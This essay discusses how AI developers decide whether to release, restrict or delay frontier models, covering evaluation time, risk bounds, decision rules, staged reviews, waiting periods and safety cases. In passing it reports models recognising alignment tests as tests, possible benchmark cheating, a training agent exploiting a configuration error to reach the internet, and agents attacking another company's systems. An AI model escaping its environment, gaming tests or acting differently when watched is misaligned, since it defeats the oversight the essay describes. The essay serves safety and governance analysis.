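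METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. A team with 240 working days a year could spend 20 days on each of 12 models or five days on each of 48. Longer evaluations make more sense for models with new abilities or uses, while a short check may be enough for a minor update.

A longer testing period can also mean testing an older version. If the developer keeps training the model until a week before release, an evaluator who wants 20 working days has to start with an unfinished model. A reasonable compromise is to develop and run most of the tests on the early version, then repeat the most informative ones on the final version. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version of Opus 4.6, which made its early results more useful.

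Some questions can't be answered in a testing period before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI speeds up its research. Evaluators could do this work throughout the year, including while a developer is using a model internally but hasn't released it. A compulsory waiting period before release would not cover that internal use.

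### Silence, a judgement or a bound

A bound is the most useful result if the tests can support one, because a decision-maker can compare it with a limit. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. METR's whole range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is below six hours, so that model doesn't need them. METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first is 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40, the second has a range that extends to both sides of the limit, and the third is far above the limit. Publishing only the first would have made the decision look easy, when it actually depended on an unresolved question about cheating.

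Even when evaluators can't provide a usable bound, their qualified judgement can help, because they often know more than their tests show. METR had watched Mythos 5 fail in particular ways and could compare it with many earlier models. A manager who received only the 38 task results would have had to make that comparison with less experience. But the qualification can get lost, as it partly did when Anthropic called the findings "consistent". Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating the limitation in the same sentence as the conclusion: "We think Mythos 5 can't automate multi-week research projects, but our tests were too easy to rule it out." They should also separate their own results from evidence supplied by the developer, since a company that cites an outside judgement based on its own data may be counting the same evidence twice.

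Apollo's best choice was to decline to judge the model's alignment, because its preliminary tests could barely distinguish an aligned model from one that was hiding misalignment. A favourable judgement would have added an outside organisation's reputation to Anthropic's case but almost no evidence. If Apollo had published nothing, though, readers wouldn't have known whether it had found a problem, run out of time or never tested the model. In explaining its decision, Apollo also reported that the model often recognised Apollo's tests as tests, which is a reason to be cautious about other alignment tests of Opus 4.6.

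## Choosing between release, restricted release and delay

Even a sound upper bound on a system's risk doesn't settle whether to release it, restrict it or delay it, because the true risk may be far lower. Suppose the invoice company most fears a fraud that empties its main account. Its evaluators have simulated 600 years of payments, including attacks, and the agent never allowed one. The usual calculation for a clean record puts the chance of such a loss in a year of full use below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence, but the true chance could still be one in a million. If the company multiplies 0.5% by the size of the loss, it gets the largest expected loss that the bound allows, which may be far more than it should expect.

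The fraud would cost €10 million, and a year of full use would save €40,000. The company could also let the agent handle only a tenth of the money, which would cut the expected loss to a tenth. It would still get a quarter of the saving if it gave the agent the payments that take clerks longest.

| Choice | Benefit | Expected loss at the bound | Net result at the bound | Net result if the agent never fails |
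|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Restricted release | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $p$ is the true yearly chance of the fraud under full use, full release is worth $4-1000p$ and restricted release is worth $1-100p$. Full release is best if $p$ is below 0.33%, restricted release if $p$ is between 0.33% and 1%, and no release if $p$ is above 1%. An upper bound of 0.5% on $p$ rules out the last range but leaves the other two possible.

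Restricted release yields a net gain at the bound only because it reduces the benefit by a smaller proportion than the loss. If a tenth of the exposure brought a tenth of the benefit, the company would gain 0.4 and lose 0.5, which is still a net loss, as with full release.

### Assuming the worst

The company could treat the 0.5% bound as the true rate and choose the option that does best at that rate, which is restricted release. It then doesn't need to estimate how far below 0.5% the rate lies, so nobody can argue for a full release by guessing low. This makes most sense when the harm is irreversible. If the agent's failures were many small overpayments, the company could withdraw the agent after the first few. But the fraud would take all the money at once, and if it bankrupted the company, the company would have no later savings to offset the loss.

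The main objection to this rule is that it depends only on the worst rate. The company would restrict the agent even if it had excellent reasons to think the risk was close to zero, and would give up 3 a year if the agent was in fact safe. Another cautious rule, minimising the largest possible regret, leads to the opposite choice. Regret is the difference between the company's result and the best result it could have had if it had known the true rate. The largest regret is 1.5 for full release, when the rate is 0.5%, and 3 for restricted release, when the rate is zero. Under this rule the company should release the agent in full, so telling managers to "be cautious" doesn't determine which option they should choose.

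The rule of assuming the worst also can't be applied sensibly when evaluators can't put an upper bound on a model's abilities. METR couldn't do so for Claude Mythos 5, so a strict version of the rule would have forbidden its release, however unlikely a catastrophe seemed.

### Adding a prior

The company could instead judge how likely each failure rate is and choose the option with the highest expected value. In this example, the loss is proportional to the rate, so only the average rate matters. If the company considered all rates equally likely before the simulations, 600 clean years bring the average down to 1 in 602, or 0.17%. Full release is then worth 2.3 on average and restricted release 0.8.

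The best argument for this method is that it can include doubts that the bound leaves out. Suppose the simulator may have missed a type of fraud that has a 20% chance of succeeding in a year of full use. The clean simulations are no evidence against such a fraud, so the company has to judge how likely it is that the simulator missed one.

| Doubt about the simulator | Average failure rate | Full release | Restricted release | Best choice |
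|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 2.3 | 0.8 | Full release |
| 1% | 0.36% | 0.4 | 0.6 | Restricted release |
| 5% | 1.16% | −7.6 | −0.2 | No release |

The table also shows the main objection, which is that the same 600 clean years can justify any of the three choices, depending on a doubt that nobody can measure. A developer that wants to release will be tempted to set that doubt at zero. The company can reduce this problem by calculating the levels of doubt at which the best choice changes. Restricted release is best for any doubt between about 0.8% and 4.2%, so managers who can't agree on an exact figure may still agree on what to do.

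An expected-value calculation can account for irreversible harm if the company counts all of it. Suppose bankruptcy would also destroy a business worth another €20 million, which raises the harm from 1,000 to 3,000. Even if the company fully trusted the simulator, full release would then lose 1.0 on average, while restricted release would gain 0.5. The method works less well for harms such as deaths, where people disagree about whether any benefit to a company could compensate for them.

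### Who has to prove what

A third option is a default such as "no release without sufficient evidence". Suppose the company defines sufficient evidence as a bound of 0.4%, the rate at which full release breaks even. It then needs about 750 clean years instead of 600 before release, which may take one more night of computing. This default puts the burden of proof on the party that can most easily supply the evidence. Under the opposite default, the company may release the agent unless someone shows that it is too dangerous, so it could avoid bad results by not testing.

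By default, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". It also requires safeguards during the development of models that reach the "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release those models. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject their advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The weak point is the word "sufficiently", because the people who interpret it work for a company that gains from the release.

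The other objection is that withholding a useful system can also do harm. Suppose the company's clerks have a 0.3% chance each year of falling for the same fraud. Keeping them then has an expected loss of 3. At the bound, full release scores −1, restricted release −2.2 and no release −3, so full release is now best even if the company assumes the worst about the agent. A company that compares the agent with perfect clerks will therefore be too reluctant to use it.

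*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* applies this reasoning to humanity's decision about when to deploy a superintelligent system. Let $s(t)$ be the chance that the system is safe if people deploy it at time $t$, and $h(t)$ the rate of extinction risk from everything else. The best time to deploy is when

$$\frac{s'(t)}{s(t)}=h(t)$$

If another year of safety work would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%, the relative gain is 1.1%. Waiting is worthwhile if the background risk is 0.3% a year, but not if it is 2%. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity would eventually die out if it kept waiting. The model therefore has the uncomfortable implication that humanity should deploy the system at some point, however dangerous it is. This conclusion assumes that people cannot reduce the background risk in other ways.

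### Harm that doesn't shrink with exposure

Restricted release worked in the example because a tenth of the exposure meant a tenth of the expected loss. Suppose the danger is instead that someone steals the agent's software together with the bank passwords stored in it. The thief needs only one copy, so the expected loss at the bound is 5 under either full or restricted release. The net result is then −1 for full release and −4 for restricted release. Restricted release is always worse by 3, so the only sensible choices are to release the agent in full or not at all.

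Many dangers fall between these cases. If a share $f$ of the expected loss does not depend on exposure, the expected loss from restricted release at the bound is $5(0.1+0.9f)$, which exceeds the benefit of 1 when $f$ is above one ninth. A company considering a restricted release therefore has to estimate how much of the harm the restriction prevents.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that limiting public access to a frontier model doesn't remove the dangers of the developer's own use of it or of theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding a model may even make things worse if the developer keeps using it to build the next one. The public and policymakers then know less about what AI can do, outside safety researchers can't study or use the best models, and power concentrates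 in the few organisations that have them. If a model could take over the world, the developer may already have made the crucial mistake internally by the time the model is ready for release.

The essay tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Giving access to selected partners is only a partial solution because, in the author's view, it misses most of the benefits of a public release. The author accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release lets competitors use the model for their own AI research, which is plausibly its biggest drawback. The argument therefore depends heavily on which danger is largest. Restricting public access directly reduces exposure to misuse by strangers, but if the largest danger is a developer handing its research to a misaligned model, the restriction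 has to cover the developer's own staff.

### Matching restrictions to what was tested

A restriction is most useful when it keeps the system away from situations that nobody has tested. For each gap in the evidence about the invoice agent, the company could write down the restriction it would impose, the evidence that would justify lifting it, and the events that would end the release.

| Gap | Restriction | Evidence for lifting it | Reason to withdraw the agent |
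|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested messages from suppliers' agents | Accept invoices only by email | Hijacking tests through the new channel | A message reaches the agent by another route |
| The proof of the signature rule covers only euros | Pay only euro invoices | A finished proof for foreign currencies | A payment leaves without a required signature |
| Nobody knows whether clerks notice bad payments | Set a low daily limit | Clerks catch 59 out of 59 planted errors | A clerk approves a planted error |
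| Nobody has tested month-end reconciliation | Clerks close the books | Clean reconciliations on a copy of the system | The agent changes a closed account |

These restrictions work only if software enforces them. An instruction to ignore foreign invoices is much weaker than a payment system that rejects them, because the agent may misunderstand the instruction or obey a fraudster's instead.

A quiet year is very weak evidence about rare disasters, though the company will also be tempted to lift the restrictions after one. If the restrictions cut the chance of the fraud by a factor of ten, then even at the 0.5% bound there is a 99.95% chance that it won't happen in the first year. The company can learn more from smaller, more frequent events, such as bad payments that a clerk stopped. If the trial includes only trusted suppliers, the company will also learn nothing from it about fraudsters.

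It makes sense to require less evidence for withdrawing the agent than for giving it more freedom. If the company stops the agent because of a false alarm, its clerks do extra work for a few days, but ignoring a real alarm could cost €10 million. The managers should agree on these rules before the trial, because they will find it harder to switch the agent off once the accounts department relies on it. Some releases, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be reversed, because the developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

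AI companies restrict who can use a model as well as what it can be used for. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess its capabilities. It released the model to the public on 9 July 2026, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. A company can also tighten the conditions for release in response to new evidence. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, therefore rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and requires stronger safeguards for its release. Astra is the first OpenAI model rated at that level.

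### OpenAI's staged reviews

In November 2026, OpenAI set out separate restrictions for each stage of a model's life, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before staff can move a model to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

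| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their everyday work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI bases its protections on what it knows about a model at each stage. During research it knows least and doesn't yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm, so it keeps the model off the internet. Internal deployment gives the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its employees' messages. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, so it first tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Before a public release, it runs more evaluations and reviews the monitoring warnings from internal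 use. Outside testers also evaluate the most capable models. After release, OpenAI still restricts some abilities, offering its strongest cyberdefence and life-science tools only to people it has vetted.

An incident in September 2026 shows why a restricted release needs a quick way to withdraw the model. During training at OpenAI, an agent exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

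OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But most of the delay in September came before anyone gave that order, so the more important improvement may be that OpenAI's system now halts the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

These reviews are a default with several steps, so they depend on what counts as sufficient evidence at each step. They do at least treat internal use as a release that needs its own decision.

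### Waiting periods

A fixed waiting period avoids the question of how much evidence is enough. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. His reasons, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), are that the wait prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one and gives human researchers more time to study the new model first. Amodei had proposed 60 to 90 days as an industry-wide rule, and he calls Anthropic's version an experiment.

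A fourteen-day wait gives researchers ten working days for testing. That is more than the three AISI had to test Claude Opus 4.6, but half of the 20 that the EU's Code gives as an example of adequate time. The wait doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time well, and it ends regardless of what the researchers have found, so it has to be paired with a rule for what happens if the results are bad.

The wait is much less effective as a way of slowing AI progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a case in which AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days. He had earlier compared the race to build superintelligence to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and had understood Amodei to be proposing to slow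 down to about 50 km/h. He now corrects that figure to 85 km/h.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of waiting before using new AI models for AI research. In their model of how research speeds up as AI does more of it, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. This is a serious objection to a waiting period if the aim is to gain years. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether a model is safe before it helps build its successor, and the small delay even makes the wait easier to accept.

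Anna Wang (annawang, 2026) describes a stricter rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Developers would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) they want to use. For a set number of days after that, they could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those involving large groups of agents or long-term memory.

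The hash identifies the exact version, so a developer couldn't test one model and use another. The rule would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could keep training a checkpoint while they waited. Wang decided against banning this because a ban would lead developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint against a specific threat, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the permission.

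Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a rule with no fixed period, under which AI companies could use only publicly released models for their own research. A company that held a model back could neither sell it nor use it for research, so the public would see the strongest models sooner. But companies would also have one more reason to release a model before they had enough evidence that it was safe, so the rule works only if something else keeps unsafe models from the public.

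### Should a safety case be the gate?

A safety case could make release depend on a convincing argument rather than a set date. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes the usual version, in which a company has to argue convincingly that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until it has answered them.

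Supporters of evidence-based delays prefer them to fixed ones because their length depends on the evidence. A fixed six-month delay could hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through when it expires. OpenAI supports the evidence-based approach in its September guidelines for frontier training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, along with embedded evaluators and speed limits. He thinks a complete halt is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he believes companies can build it safely.

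Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, objects that even perfect judgement about each deployment would not be enough. Thieves could steal a company's methods and use them dangerously even if the company deployed nothing. A company that plans to stop only when danger is close may also find that it can't stop as quickly as it expected. And other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, while slowing down now shows that a company is serious.

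These are good objections to relying on safety cases alone. Companies can move the safety check earlier, as OpenAI's guidelines for training would, and governments can separately require better security. Westover wants risk assessments to inform decisions, but only as one input.

The more damaging objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Westover expects that auditors under heavy commercial pressure would approve weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. Strict auditors might instead reject every such case, which would turn the gate into a pause. METR's October review of Anthropic shows that the outcome can also depend on exactly what the gate requires. The review accepted the low risk rating but not the argument for it, so Anthropic would have passed a gate that required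 low risk but not one that required a convincing argument.

As a stopgap, Westover suggests rules that need less judgement, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a limit on the computing power used for that research. An inspector can check a model's age far more easily than an argument about its goals. But age is a poor measure of danger, because a six-month-old model that nobody has examined is no better understood than a new one. Such rules therefore mainly provide time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

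In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to how the companies reason about what they don't know. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that presents its authors' own views. The three writers want developers to estimate the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, and to halt if it exceeds the expected benefit. None of the five company frameworks they examined gave an acceptable level of remaining risk or a way to calculate one.

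Collman and colleagues use Anthropic's March 2025 policy as one example. The policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because Anthropic didn't yet understand this ability well enough, but it also required a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that risk estimates should include poorly understood dangers and be treated as more uncertain because of them. They also criticise companies for treating test results as an upper limit on a model's abilities.

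Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their frameworks, so the details may no longer apply. Another objection to demanding numbers is that the decision can depend entirely on whether someone guesses 1% or 5%, as the table of doubts showed. Collman and colleagues expect critics to attack any figures that companies publish, and think this is largely why companies should publish them. If a company has to write down 1%, others can ask why it isn't 5%, whereas the phrase "sufficiently minimized" gives them nothing specific to dispute.

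Cotra thinks that having outside investigators publish their evidence should come before setting safety standards for release, because researchers don't yet understand the risk of losing control of AI well enough to write those standards. Publication lets competitors learn which safeguards work, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and social reasons. It also lets scientists who gain nothing from faster AI progress join the debate, and lets everyone see which evaluators do careful work. She accepts that trade secrets, among other things, limit what can be published. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test, explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

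One objection is that publishing evidence doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. Cotra wants companies to keep slowing down where necessary and expects enforceable standards eventually, so she isn't proposing transparency as a substitute for restraint. Her proposal can also be combined with a gate on release. If a company had to publish the evidence behind each safety case, outsiders could see when auditors had accepted a weak argument, which is the failure Westover fears most.
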